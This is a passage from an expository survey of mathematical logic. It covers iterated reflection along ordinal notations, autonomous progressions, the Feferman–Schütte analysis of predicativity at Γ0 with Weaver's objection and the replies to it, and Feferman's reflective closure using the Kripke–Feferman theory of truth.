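Schütte's search trees already give a bound below ω^(ω²), which is much better than Feferman's. To get the best possible bound, Pakhomov and colleagues adapt a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight. For every Π_(2n+1) sentence φ, there is a computable ordering L that has length ω^n if φ is true. If φ is false, L contains a copy of the rational numbers and so has infinite descending sequences. PA + φ and PA with transfinite induction along L prove the same theorems.

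Each factor of ω accounts for two quantifiers. A program that builds an ordering cannot remove an element, even if it added the element because of a guess about a complicated statement and the guess later turns out to be wrong. If the ordering consists of copies of ω, the program can make the unwanted element part of a neighbouring copy, because adding an element near the beginning of a copy of ω doesn't change its length.

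Adding one element to the ordering for the last reflection step makes every true Π_(2n+1) sentence provable along some computable ordering of length ω^n+1. This is optimal, because some true Π_2n sentence is not provable along any computable ordering of length ω^n or less. The proof resembles the one for local reflection. For α smaller than ω^n, the statement that a piece of a computable ordering fits into α is Σ_2n. Therefore, anything provable by iterating along an ordering of length up to ω^n, however it is described, is also provable from the iteration along the standard ordering of that length together with all true Σ_2n sentences. The theorems of that combined theory form a Σ_2n set, and such a set cannot contain every true Π_2n sentence without also containing a false one.

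For notations in O the figures are different, because a notation carries more information than an ordering. From a notation one can compute, for example, whether the ordinal is a successor or a limit. With arbitrary computable orderings, an ordering with a single element is enough for any true Π_1 sentence, which is essentially the trick with PA′. In O that is impossible, since finite ordinals have unique notations. These lengths suffice:

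| True sentences | Along computable orderings | Along notations in O |
|---|---|---|
| Π_1 | 1 | ω+1 |
| Π_3 | ω+1 | ω²+1 |
| Π_5 | ω²+1 | ω³+1 |
| Π_(2n+1), for n ≥ 1 | ω^n+1 | ω^(n+1)+1 |
| All of arithmetic | below ω^ω | below ω^ω |

In the first row, the entry for O is Turing's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the other entries in that column are also optimal, but have not proved it. They did prove that no ordinal below ω^ω is enough for all true sentences. Jens Erik Fenstad had claimed a similar improvement of Feferman's bound in 1968, but Steven Savitt found a mistake in the proof a year later.

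A bound of this kind undermines Turing's idea of depth. If ω^ω is enough for every truth of arithmetic, then the smallest ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable measures little more than the sentence's number of quantifiers.

### Paths through O

So far we could use a different notation to prove each sentence. A mathematician who extended her theory step by step would not have this freedom, because once she had passed through one notation for ω, she could only go on to notations above it. A path through O represents such a sequence of extensions continued as long as possible. It contains one notation for each computable ordinal, and each notation is above all the earlier ones.

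Feferman showed in his 1962 paper that some paths are complete. His theorem also holds when one starts from a later stage instead of PA, so one can build a complete path by taking the true sentences of arithmetic in some order. The path first goes up to a notation at which the first sentence is provable, then continues to one at which the second is provable, and so on. Long stretches of further notations are added along the way so that the path reaches every computable ordinal. Every true sentence is then provable somewhere on the path, but choosing this path requires knowing at each step which sentences are true.

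In the same year, Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that some other paths are incomplete even for Π_1 sentences. One proof uses the complexity of O. Consider the numbers b for which the theory T_b is sound and which resemble notations closely enough that no infinite descending sequence below b is hyperarithmetical, meaning definable in a certain broad way. All members of O have both properties. But the set of numbers with both properties has a simpler type of definition than any that O has, so it must contain some b outside O. The genuine notations below this b form a path through O. T_b is sound, has a computable list of axioms, and includes every theory on the path. By Gödel's theorem, T_b cannot prove some true Π_1 sentence, so no theory on the path can prove it either.

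So how far a mathematician climbs through the computable ordinals does not determine what she can prove. She can go through all of them, accepting uniform reflection for each theory she reaches and never making a mistake, and still never prove some true Π_1 sentence that another path would have given her just after ω. *Truth and Turing* cites a 1972 paper by Kreisel on which problems about numbers one can solve along such paths. A natural way to prevent choosing a path with hindsight is to require a proof, at an earlier stage, that the next notation is a good one.

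### Natural notations

Someone who simply wanted to count past ω would not think of the odd notations in these proofs. They would more naturally use Cantor normal forms for ordinals below ε0, which have a clear rule for comparing two expressions. Seeing that the ordering is linear and how its limits arise doesn't require solving any open problem in number theory. Pakhomov and colleagues emphasise that in such natural systems, the number of iterations needed to obtain a theory does reflect the theory's strength. Kreisel and Lévy's theorem about PA with uniform reflection is an example.

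Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev used this to build a method for measuring the strength of theories. The method uses a formula of Schmerl's that converts a short iteration of a strong reflection principle into a longer iteration of a weaker one, without changing which Π_n sentences are provable. In a related result, Pakhomov and Walsh showed that for theories that also cover sets of numbers, the number of iterations of a suitable reflection principle measures strength in the way Turing wanted.

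Logicians have no accepted definition of a natural notation system, although they tend to agree about the examples. As a remedy, Turing fixed one notation for a large ordinal and used only the notations it provides for smaller ordinals. This restores a classification of theorems by depth but, as he observed, it also places all the resulting theories inside one theory. Whichever notation one fixes, some true Π_1 sentence therefore has no depth.

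## Autonomous progressions, which must prove each ordinal before using it

Turing's shortcut to Goldbach's conjecture works only if the mathematician can use lim(e) without first justifying that it is a notation. In an autonomous progression, she can move to the theory at a notation a only if a theory she has already reached proves that a codes a well-ordering.

The restriction makes Turing's program useless to her. Any extension of PA that proves that lim(e) is a good notation also proves Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would put lim(e) below itself.

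Feferman's completeness theorem fails for autonomous progressions. Each step rests on a finite chain of proofs that a program can check, so a program can list every theorem the progression reaches. If the starting theory is sound, Gödel's theorem implies that some true Π_1 sentence is missing from the list. The progression also ends at a definite ordinal, which one can try to calculate.

Since the language of PA cannot express that a codes a well-ordering, autonomous progressions usually use the language of second-order arithmetic, which also has variables for sets of numbers. Write I(a) for this statement:

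> If a set contains each element below a whenever it contains all the smaller ones, then it contains everything below a.

### Kreisel's proposal

Kreisel proposed the autonomy condition in a 1958 lecture, *Ordinal logics and the characterization of informal concepts of proof*. He wanted to determine exactly what someone can prove using a way of reasoning that had been described only loosely. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) lists his work on reflection principles and finitary mathematics among the forerunners of what he later called informal rigour.

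Finitist mathematics deals with particular numbers and computations, without treating the numbers as a completed infinite whole. David Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of ordinary mathematics using only finitist means. Kreisel's finitist starts from a theory of primitive recursive functions and may iterate reflection along an ordering once she has shown, by means she already has, that the ordering is well-founded. This progression ends at ε0 and proves the same computable functions total as PA. The finitist can justify transfinite induction up to each tower ω_k, but not up to ε0, so she cannot carry out Gentzen's consistency proof for PA.

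The philosopher and logician William Tait puts the limit of finitism much lower, at primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a quantifier-free theory of primitive recursive functions. In *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis* (2006), he says that a finitist can accept each deduction in PRA but not the general statement that all of them are valid. In *Unfolding finitist arithmetic* (2010), Feferman and Strahm trace the difference between the two limits to one rule. They ask what one ought to accept if one accepts a basic finitist system, and the answer is equivalent to PRA. It becomes equivalent to PA if they add a form of the Bar Rule, which allows transfinite induction for further statements once one has proved an ordering well-founded. The same kind of inference later became the main point of dispute about predicative mathematics.

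### Sets defined from below

Predicative mathematics was the second case. A definition is impredicative if it refers to a totality that includes the thing being defined. Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell blamed such definitions for the paradoxes of set theory. Russell's paradox comes from the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, whose definition refers to all classes, including the one being defined. But impredicative definitions also occur in ordinary analysis, for example in the usual proof that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound. In 1918 Hermann Weyl showed that a large part of nineteenth-century analysis can be developed without them. He took the natural numbers and unrestricted induction on them as given, and accepted only sets of numbers definable by arithmetical formulas.

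One can go further than Weyl by building sets in levels, an idea that goes back to Russell. Crosilla (2018), in *Predicativity and Feferman*, describes the construction, called the ramified hierarchy:

- R_0 is empty.
- R_(α+1) consists of the sets of numbers definable by formulas whose set quantifiers range only over R_α.
- If λ is a limit ordinal, R_λ is the union of the earlier levels.

R_1 contains the arithmetically definable sets. R_2 also contains the set of code numbers of true arithmetical sentences, which is not in R_1 by Tarski's theorem. Each step is predicatively acceptable because it uses only sets from the previous level. It is harder to say how many steps there are, because the notion of an arbitrary ordinal is no more predicative than the notion of an arbitrary set.

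The first attempt to solve this required only definitions. Level α was available if some earlier level contained a well-ordering of length α. Results of Clifford Spector and Stephen Kleene show that the hierarchy then goes through all the computable ordinals, and in 1960 Kreisel tentatively identified the predicative sets with the sets it produces. Crosilla quotes Feferman's objection that the ordering must in fact be a well-ordering, a notion that involves all sets of numbers. A predicativist may have defined the ordering without being in a position to know that it is one.

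For each ordinal α there is a formal theory RA_α, ramified analysis up to level α. Its axioms describe the levels, and each of its set variables is labelled with the level it ranges over. Under Kreisel's autonomy condition, the reasoner may use RA_α only if she has proved, in a theory already available to her, that a notation for α codes a well-ordering. This condition lowers the limit from the first non-computable ordinal to a much smaller one called Γ0.

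### The climb to Γ0

The ordinals below Γ0 can be named using functions introduced by Oswald Veblen. The first is φ_0(α) = ω^α. The next, φ_1, lists the ordinals β for which ω^β = β, so φ_1(0) is ε0 and φ_1(1) is ε1. The function φ_2 lists the ordinals β for which φ_1(β) = β. In general, for α above 0, φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged.

A reasoner who has sets can prove transfinite induction for larger ordinals than PA can, because she can state in one formula what PA can only state and prove case by case. Suppose she may quantify over the sets in R_1. Let J(β) be the formula "transfinite induction up to β holds for every set in R_1". If φ defines a set in R_1, so does the formula φ′ that Gentzen's method forms from it. Hence J(β) implies J(ω^β). By ordinary induction on k, J holds for every tower ω_k, and therefore for ε0.

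With longer runs of levels, she can handle the step from one solution of ω^β = β to the next as she handled Gentzen's step, and so move on to φ_2, φ_3 and beyond. In general, if one can build sequences of sets of length α, defining each set arithmetically from the ones before, then transfinite induction holds up to φ_α(0), as Nik Weaver states in *Feferman-Schutte* (2006).

The climb alternates between the two. The reasoner proves that ε0 is well-ordered, which entitles her to ε0 levels of sets. With these she proves that φ_ε0(0) is well-ordered, which entitles her to that many levels, and so on. Writing γ_n for the ordinals she reaches:

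> γ_1 = ε0, and γ_(n+1) = φ_α(0) with α = γ_n.

The limit of this sequence is Γ0, the smallest ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α.

Feferman in 1964 and Schütte in 1965 independently proved that she gets no further. The proof eliminates lemmas, as in the analysis of PA. Roughly, a proof of height β that uses α levels becomes a lemma-free proof of height at most φ_α(β), and a lemma-free proof that an ordinal is well-ordered must be about as tall as that ordinal. If α and β are below Γ0, so is φ_α(β), so no theory available below Γ0 can prove that Γ0 is well-ordered.

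Feferman also had versions without levels, which are closer to the progressions of the previous sections. They start from an ordinary theory of numbers and sets, and the theory S_a at notation a includes uniform reflection for the earlier theories. The only change is that each notation must be proved good before it is used. As before, no finite chain of notations leads from 0 to a notation for Γ0 with the theory at each notation proving that the next notation is good. Feferman later reached Γ0 again by a method that uses a truth predicate and doesn't mention ordinals.

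Most logicians came to call Γ0 the ordinal of predicativity. Feferman was more careful at first, writing in his 1964 paper that "we are not convinced that the matter has been settled conclusively" (quoted in Simpson 1998, *Predicativity*).

### What an outsider sees

An outside observer can see that the reasoner will reach every ordinal in the sequence γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, ..., and that their supremum, Γ0, is therefore well-ordered too. The reasoner can confirm that each γ_n is well-ordered when she reaches it, but on Feferman and Schütte's analysis she cannot assert that all of them are, because she could then conclude that Γ0 is well-ordered.

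The situation resembles that of PA and Goodstein's theorem, where PA proves each instance G(n) but not the general statement. A finite combinatorial statement illustrates this. Call a finite set X of positive integers 0-dense if it has at least two elements and at least as many elements as its smallest member. X is (n+1)-dense if, whenever two collections cover the subsets of X and each contains all initial segments of its members, X has an n-dense subset Y whose subsets all lie in the same collection. Simpson reports a theorem, which he proved with Harvey Friedman and Kenneth McAloon, that the statement "for every n there is an n-dense set" is equivalent to uniform reflection, for Π_2 sentences, for a theory called IR, which is Feferman's formalization of everything provable along the climb. So the predicativist can prove for each n that there is an n-dense set, by exhibiting one if need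 be, but she cannot prove the general statement unless she trusts the whole climb at once.

With PA, the explanation was that the mathematician had not yet accepted uniform reflection. The predicativist has accepted it every time she proved a notation good, so it is less clear why she stops at Γ0.

### Weaver's objection

Weaver pressed this question in *Predicativity beyond Γ0* (2005). He begins with a difficulty for any attempt to fix the limits of a rational person's reasoning. If we can show that she would accept every statement in some collection, she should be able to see this too, and then go beyond the collection by, for example, asserting that it is consistent. (This argument later found a use in work on self-modifying agents.) He allows that she might have some special limitation that prevents it. A finitist, for instance, may not recognise an infinite collection as a legitimate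 object. But in the case of Γ0 he thinks that no such excuse is available. His argument can be set out like this, with a_n as a notation for γ_n:

1. For each n, the reasoner can prove that a_n codes a well-ordering.
2. The step from a_n to a_(n+1) is the same every time, so a single argument shows that if a_n codes a well-ordering, then a_(n+1) does.
3. She accepts ordinary induction on the natural numbers for any statement she understands.
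4. So she should conclude that every a_n codes a well-ordering. Since every ordinal below Γ0 is below some γ_n, it follows that Γ0 is well-ordered.

Feferman and Schütte's own theorem supplies the first premise, and predicativists since Poincaré have accepted the third. The argument therefore depends on whether she has the general argument in the second premise or only its instances. Weaver expresses the difference by comparing a rule with an implication:

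The rule allows us to infer A(n) once we have proved I(a) and found that S_a proves A(n). The corresponding implication is the statement that, for every a and n, if I(a) holds and S_a proves A(n), then A(n) holds.

The autonomous progression gives her the rule. The implication would take her past Γ0.

Simpson compares IR, which works with rules, to ATR_0, a theory that has the corresponding implication as an axiom. Under this axiom, if an ordering is a well-ordering, there is a hierarchy of sets along it. Yet ATR_0 also has the ordinal Γ0. It can prove that if γ_n is well-ordered then so is γ_(n+1), but it allows induction on the natural numbers only for sets. The statement "γ_n is well-ordered" does not define a set in ATR_0, so the theory cannot apply induction to it. Avron (2024), in *Poincaré–Weyl's predicativity*, points out that with unrestricted induction the theory has a much larger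 ordinal. Predicativists accept unrestricted induction, so only the difference between the rule and the implication can keep them below Γ0.

Weaver also objects that the predicativist is not entitled to the rule. The natural way to justify trusting S_a when a codes a well-ordering is by induction. If S_b is sound for every b below a, then S_a is sound, and so all the theories up to a are sound. But I(a) allows induction only for sets, so she would have to form the set of all b for which S_b is sound. The definition of that set is not predicative, and the language of second-order arithmetic cannot express it. *Predicative well-ordering* (Weaver 2018) makes this its central argument. In ordinary mathematics, induction for sets and induction for properties are equivalent because every property of numbers defines a set, a principle the predicativist rejects.

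One can weaken the requirement for moving up the progression so that she only has to know that she can build a hierarchy of sets of length a, not that all of S_a is sound. This still takes induction for a statement about the existence of sets, and Weaver argues that I(a) does not supply that induction.

Together, the two objections form a dilemma. If she cannot get from induction for sets to the next hierarchy, she does not reach γ_2 by this route. If she can because she understands why the step works in general, she goes past Γ0. Weaver writes that each new success "has to come as a surprise" to her if she is to stop exactly at Γ0.

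### Kreisel's answers

Kreisel faced a version of the objection long before Weaver, who finds three answers in Kreisel's writings. In the 1958 lecture, Kreisel says that the general principle involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that every application of the rule involves that concept just as much.

A later answer, as Weaver reconstructs it from an obscure passage, depends on which sets are available. The proof that γ_(n+2) is well-ordered uses sets that, for the predicativist, do not yet exist when she has only reached γ_n, so she cannot survey the whole series of proofs in advance. This explains how she could accept each proof without accepting the series. But Weaver observes that the same reasoning would also stop her from accepting R_ω. To accept R_ω, she has to see that R_n exists for every n, and the construction of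 each level uses sets that are unavailable at earlier levels. If she can reason about sets she does not yet have in that case, it is unclear why she cannot do so at Γ0.

In his last answer, Kreisel suggested that she uses the formal derivation of I(a) as a pattern for justifying the next level, without relying on a general understanding of well-orderings. He thought that the work of Feferman and Schütte probably contained the details, but that the main problem was still to formulate what was needed.

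### The exchange of 2005 and 2006

Aatu Koskensilta developed this last idea on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, where several logicians answered Weaver in April 2006. In *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism* he sketches a possible argument, in which one turns a proof in S_a into an infinite tree, uses the derivation of I(a) to remove the lemmas, and then applies a definition of truth for sentences of limited complexity. One can follow the reasoning in any particular case without the general notion of a well-founded tree. But seeing that it works in every case requires that notion, which is impredicative and therefore available to the outsider but not to the predicativist.

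Koskensilta also gives a counterexample to the idea that an agent must be able to see whatever we can see about her. In a post in the thread that Tait also joined, he says that he accepts the existence of measurable cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not prove they exist. He therefore believes that ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent. He can infer that, for each number n, Weaver would accept that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in that theory, since Weaver need only check. But he cannot infer from this whether Weaver would accept that the theory is consistent.

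The example does show that accepting each instance need not lead to accepting the generalization. *Weaver's error?* (Friedman 2006) makes the similar point that a person may follow a rule without accepting that it is valid. Feferman accepts that predicativists may follow such a rule, but he is describing them from outside and need not claim that they accept his description.

Weaver agrees that the rule does not imply the implication, but he asks for a coherent set of beliefs, predicative or not, that would lead someone to accept every instance of the rule without accepting the implication. Measurable cardinals do not provide one, because each instance there can be justified by direct checking, and the predicativist has no such independent check on S_a. Koskensilta's infinite trees are the right kind of answer, but he offered only a sketch. Weaver argues that even if someone completed it,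 the method for turning derivations of I(a) into justifications would presumably fit into a formal theory, and one application of reflection to that theory would give the predicativist the implication.

Tait defended the possibility that a formal system captures a conception exactly. He thought that the predicativist needs to know only that the formulas at the next level are meaningful, and that soundness then follows. He proposed that a formula is meaningful if the process of passing from it to its components, and from those to theirs, must eventually end. For formulas at level β, this requires that there be no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below β. But a proof in ramified analysis covers only descending sequences that belong to some bounded level, so it does not rule out others. Tait therefore conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had really answered the question Weaver had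 raised about the analysis.

Feferman's position is harder to establish. He wrote Weaver a detailed critique, which Weaver posted with Feferman's permission and announced in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"* (2005). Friedman reports one argument from it, that an objection like Weaver's would count automatically against any formal analysis of a very general kind. According to Weaver, the critique did not directly answer the point about the rule and the implication, and Feferman seemed to regard autonomous progressions as superseded by his later systems. Weaver also quotes a 1979 paper in which Feferman voiced a similar worry, that a well-ordering statement seems to justify iterating accepted principles only impredicatively. Feferman's later systems avoid ordinals for this reason, though Weaver argues that they bring in the same inference in other ways.

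### Where the dispute stands

Nobody disputes the theorem that someone who follows the rule as a fixed policy, without asking why it is reliable, will reach every ordinal below Γ0 and no further. But this is a rather thin model of self-trust, because it describes her habit of extending her theory and leaves out her reasons. If she extends it because she understands why a proof of I(a) makes S_a trustworthy, it is hard to see what could limit that understanding to one case at a time. The defenders of Γ0 have shown that such a limitation is logically possible, but they have not yet described someone who has it for a good reason.

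Friedman does not think this matters much. He doubts that there is a single notion of predicativity to analyse, and he regards Γ0 as an interesting stopping place that fits the informal idea well. He told Weaver that he would not object to someone who merely found the analysis unconvincing. Weaver answers that Γ0 does not match practice either, since predicative reasoning in ordinary mathematics gets only to about φ_ε0(0).

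Weaver thinks that a predicativist can legitimately reach Γ0 with hierarchies of truth predicates, but that the same method goes well beyond it, at least to the small Veblen ordinal. He suspects that predicative reasoning may have no exact limit. Avron, who calls himself a true predicativist, also gets past Γ0, using a set theory based on Poincaré's idea that a predicative definition must keep its meaning when new sets are introduced. Most logicians still use Γ0 as the boundary, and Avron complains that they have almost totally ignored Weaver's criticism.

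## Feferman's reflective closure of a theory

An autonomous progression needs notations for ordinals, a formula that describes all its stages, and a language that can express that an ordering is a well-ordering. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, Feferman (1991) looked for a simpler way to say what someone ought to accept if she has accepted a theory. He wanted a single theory that one could write down directly from the axioms of the original theory, and he called it the reflective closure. He had presented the idea in a 1979 talk, and other logicians published on it well before his paper appeared.

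### The trouble with ordinals

Someone who accepts PA accepts statements about numbers. If a logician describes what else that person is committed to by giving her a notation system and telling her how far to iterate along it, part of what she ends up accepting came from the logician. Cantini (2023), in *Reflecting and unfolding*, lists this first among the difficulties of the older approach, and adds that it takes a lot of technical work to argue that well-orderings are implicit in arithmetical knowledge. The autonomy condition helps, but someone still has to supply the notations.

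She could iterate truth instead of reflection. She adds a predicate T_0 for the truth of arithmetical sentences, with axioms strong enough to prove global reflection for PA, then a predicate T_1 for the truth of sentences containing T_0, and so on. This goes much further than reflection in the language of PA. Halbach reports that an autonomous progression of uniform reflection over PA proves the same arithmetical sentences as finitely many levels of truth, while an autonomous progression of truth predicates reaches every level below Γ0. But the truth predicates are indexed by ordinals, so she still needs the notations. Feferman replaced the series with one predicate that also applies to sentences containing it.

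### The Kripke–Feferman axioms

The danger is the liar paradox. Gödel's construction yields a sentence λ of the form "l is not true", where l is a name for λ itself. If λ is true exactly when what it states is the case, we get a contradiction.

In 1975 Saul Kripke described a way around this. We start by counting true equations as true and false ones as false. We then settle further sentences from those already settled. For example, "φ is true" becomes true once φ has become true, and false once φ has become false. We continue, into the transfinite if necessary, until nothing changes. We settle "2 + 2 = 4" at the start and "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" a step later. We never settle λ, because we would have to settle it before itself.

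The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, axiomatizes the result. It adds to PA the predicates T for truth and F for falsity, and allows induction for all formulas containing them. The remaining axioms are:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value, and false if and only if they have different values.
- "s is true" is true if and only if the sentence named by s is true, and false if and only if that sentence is false.
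- "s is false" is true if and only if the sentence named by s is false, and false if and only if that sentence is true.
- "Not φ" is true if and only if φ is false, and false if and only if φ is true.
- "φ and ψ" is true if and only if both are true, and false if and only if at least one is false.
- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every n, and false if and only if φ(n) is false for some n.

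The second and third axioms let a single predicate cover all the levels. The fourth distinguishes being false from merely not being true, and no axiom requires every sentence to be true or false. The second and fourth axioms imply that λ is true if and only if it is false, so it is either both or neither. Many versions of KF add an axiom that no sentence is both, which makes λ neither. This axiom doesn't affect which arithmetical sentences the theory proves.

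### Deriving reflection for PA

KF proves uniform reflection for PA by carrying out the argument sketched in the first section, that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth.

A sentence is determinate if it is true or false but not both. Equations are determinate, and the axioms imply that negations, conjunctions and universal statements are determinate when the sentences they are built from are. By induction on the number of logical symbols, every arithmetical sentence is determinate. For such sentences, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true, so truth behaves classically. So for each arithmetical formula φ(x), KF proves that, for every n, the sentence φ(n) is true if and only if φ(n).

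This immediately gives the truth of PA's axioms for addition and multiplication. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but one argument covers them all. For any arithmetical formula φ(x), suppose that φ(0) and "for every x, if φ(x) then φ(x+1)" are both true. Then φ(n+1) is true whenever φ(n) is. Applying induction to the statement "φ(n) is true" shows that φ(n) is true for every n, so "for every x, φ(x)" is true.

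The rules of logic preserve truth. For instance, if φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true, then "not φ" is not true, so ψ must be true. By induction on the length of proofs, everything PA proves is true. In particular, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true, and therefore φ(n) holds. This is uniform reflection for PA, so KF proves Goodstein's theorem.

All of these inductions were about truth, and the result depends on them. Cantini reports that if KF allows induction only for formulas without T and F, its arithmetical theorems are exactly those of PA, although the truth axioms still make some proofs enormously shorter.

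### How far the ordinary closure reaches

Once the mathematician has KF, she can repeat the argument for sentences that contain the truth predicate. The sentences of level 0 are the arithmetical ones, and those of level α apply the truth predicate only to sentences of lower levels. If all sentences of lower levels are determinate, so are those of level α. To prove that the sentences of all levels below α are determinate, she therefore needs transfinite induction up to α for the formula "every sentence of level x is determinate".

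This formula contains T, and KF has induction for such formulas. Gentzen's method from the first section then gives her transfinite induction up to each tower ω_k, and hence every level below ε0, without her having to be told about ε0 in advance.

Determinate formulas can also take the place of sets, with n belonging to the "set" φ when φ(n) is true. This reproduces the ramified hierarchy from the previous section level by level. Feferman proved that KF, the ordinary reflective closure of PA, has the same strength as ramified analysis below ε0. He established the upper bound by translating KF into a theory of known strength. KF can justify exactly the well-orderings below φ_ε0(0).

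### Open-ended schemes

The ordinary closure stops at ε0 levels even though it proves induction along much longer orderings. Given α levels, the mathematician can prove transfinite induction up to φ_α(0) for arithmetical formulas, and even φ_2(0) is far larger than ε0. But to build more levels, she needs this induction for a formula containing T, and she has not proved it for such formulas.

Feferman's second version removes this obstacle. It adds to the language of arithmetic a predicate letter P, about which it assumes nothing, and states induction as the single axiom "if P(0), and P(x+1) whenever P(x), then P(x) for every x". The truth axioms treat P like an ordinary arithmetical predicate, so "P(n)" is true if P holds of n and false otherwise. There is also a substitution rule:

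> From a theorem φ(P) that does not contain T or F, infer φ(ψ), where ψ is any formula, with or without T and F.

The idea is that someone who accepts induction is ready to apply it to any vocabulary she comes to recognise as meaningful, not only to formulas in some fixed language.

Once the mathematician has α levels of truth for sentences that may contain P, she can prove transfinite induction up to φ_α(0) for P. The substitution rule extends this to every formula, including "every sentence of level x is determinate", so she then has φ_α(0) levels and can repeat the process. The autonomous progressions grow in the same way and have the same limit, so the schematic closure of PA matches ramified analysis below Γ0 in strength.

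Cantini's survey gives the strengths of the different versions, including one that allows induction only for statements of the form "φ(x) is true":

| Theory | Same strength as |
|---|---|
| KF, induction without T and F | PA |
| KF, induction for "φ(x) is true" | ramified analysis below ω^ω |
| KF, induction for all formulas | ramified analysis below ε0 |
| Schematic closure | ramified analysis below Γ0 |

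The open-ended reading of induction doesn't fully justify the substitution rule. KF already allowed induction for every formula containing T, but the rule also allows substitution for P in theorems proved using truth. Those proofs treat P as determinate, and a formula ψ containing T may not be determinate, so replacing P by ψ throughout such a proof might not give another proof.

This resembles the problematic inference in the previous section, where the predicativist had proved induction for sets but needed it for a property that defined no set. Weaver accordingly objects in *Predicativity beyond Γ0* that schematic predicate variables and a truth predicate that applies to itself both look impredicative. Feferman has removed the ordinals from the description of the theory, but the disputed step remains.

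### Unfolding

Feferman came to think that these theories had an air of artificiality. According to Cantini, the complaints were that truth axioms may be less evident than the axioms of arithmetic and that coding sentences as numbers distracts from the subject matter. Strahm (2016) recounts in *Unfolding schematic systems* that Feferman introduced an alternative called unfolding in 1996. Unfolding is meant to determine which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, one ought to accept if one has accepted a system of schematic axioms.

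For ordinary arithmetic, Feferman and Strahm start with only zero, successor, predecessor, and induction for P. They add operations, which are rules that apply to numbers or to other operations and need not always give a value. These suffice to define functions by recursion. Addition, for example, comes from the rules x + 0 = x and x + (y+1) = (x + y) + 1. To show that the sum always exists, one substitutes "x + y has a value" for P(y) in the induction axiom. Multiplication works the same way. If one stops here, the unfolding is equivalent to PA, so even addition and multiplication are things one is supposed to accept because one accepts counting and induction.

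The full unfolding also has predicates, ways of combining them with the logical operations, and an operation called join. Given a sequence of predicates p_0, p_1, p_2, …, join forms one predicate that holds of a pair (u, v) when p_v holds of u. Join is needed to get past limit levels because it collects infinitely many levels in a single object. Feferman and Strahm again obtained predicative analysis, up to Γ0, for the full unfolding, whereas the unfolding without join has only the strength of the finite levels of ramified analysis. The substitution rule is as important as before, since Cantini shows that the system without it is no stronger than ramified analysis below ε0.

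Starting from a different system gives a different result. Feferman and Strahm's finitist arithmetic has the logical operations "and", "or" and "there is", but not "for every number", and it allows negation only of equations. Its unfolding is equivalent to PRA, or to PA if the Bar Rule is added, as the previous section noted. Sebastian Eberhard and Strahm applied the procedure to a still weaker system of strings of bits and obtained a theory whose computable functions are those a program can compute in polynomial time. In the other direction, Ulrik Buchholtz started from a theory of inductive definitions and obtained a system well beyond Γ0.

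The result of the procedure depends largely on the logic one starts with, so it isn't always Γ0. The procedure yields predicative analysis if that logic allows quantification over all the numbers, and PRA otherwise.

### Was truth part of what she accepted?

A mathematician who accepts PA has not used a word for truth, so one could object that Feferman gives her a theory of truth from outside, just as the older approach gave her ordinals. In *Proof "from the book"*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, one contributor agrees that the truth axioms are not implicit in the theory but maintains that their arithmetical consequences are. This is hard to defend without another way to derive those consequences, since it is unclear how she could be committed to a conclusion without being committed to the premises.

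A better defence starts from soundness. If accepting PA commits her to "everything PA proves is true", then it also commits her to whatever she needs to understand that sentence, and the truth axioms for arithmetical sentences do little more than explain the word "true". But this defence assumes the commitment to soundness, and Halbach suspects that there is no such implicit commitment. In his view, results about reflective closures show how far someone can get with a particular resource, not what she had already accepted.

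Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, take an intermediate position. They think that anyone who accepts a theory must accept a few principles about truth, such as the statement that its axioms are true. Whether she must also accept reflection depends on her reasons for accepting the theory. This division is reasonable because truth axioms without induction for T prove no new theorems of arithmetic. If she accepted induction for every property of numbers that she understands, and she understands "true", she has no obvious reason to exclude truth from induction. If she accepted only the instances of induction that PA contains, accepting Feferman's theory requires a new commitment.

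### Why this theory of truth?

With the axiom that no sentence is both true and false, KF proves that λ is not true. Since this is what λ states, KF also proves λ. Strangely, someone who reasons in KF with this axiom therefore asserts λ while denying that λ is true.

This is because KF is formulated in classical logic, while the sentences it proves true obey a logic in which sentences can be neither true nor false. For example, KF proves "λ or not λ", but with the consistency axiom it also proves that this disjunction is not true. *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) observes that such an asymmetry casts doubt on whether KF is an acceptable theory of truth.

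William Reinhardt had suggested using KF only as an instrument and accepting just those sentences that KF proves to be true. Halbach and Leon Horsten investigated whether KF's classical reasoning is merely a convenience for this purpose. They used a theory called PKF, which describes the same notion of truth but also uses the logic with gaps for its own proofs. PKF proves far fewer arithmetical sentences than KF, which suggests that the classical reasoning is more than a convenience.

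Several other approaches nevertheless recover much of what KF gives:

- Feferman later proposed a theory in which the usual truth principles apply only to determinate sentences, and its basic version has the same strength as KF.
- *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) presents a theory of truth in a nonclassical logic that, with a substitution rule, also reaches Γ0.
- *The Power of Naive Truth* argues that one can carry out all of classical predicative analysis in a nonclassical theory of truth.
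- *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) starts from principles for passing between φ and "φ is true" and adds reflection repeatedly. After n rounds, it recovers the levels of truth below ω^(ω·n).

The limits therefore don't depend on every detail of KF. But some plausible theories of truth have different limits. Feferman found it reasonably convincing to read T as grounded truth, on which a sentence is true only if Kripke's process makes it true. KF doesn't fully express this, because it leaves open whether the "truth-teller" is true, although the process never makes it true. The truth-teller is a sentence of the form "l is true", where l names that same sentence. John Burgess proposed a version of KF with a scheme stating that T contains nothing more than its axioms require. This version can interpret a theory of inductive definitions, which goes far beyond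 Γ0. A predicativist could reject Burgess's scheme, because it characterises truth as the smallest of all the candidates, and truth is itself one of them. But then it is her predicativism, and not just the notion of truth, that keeps her below Γ0.

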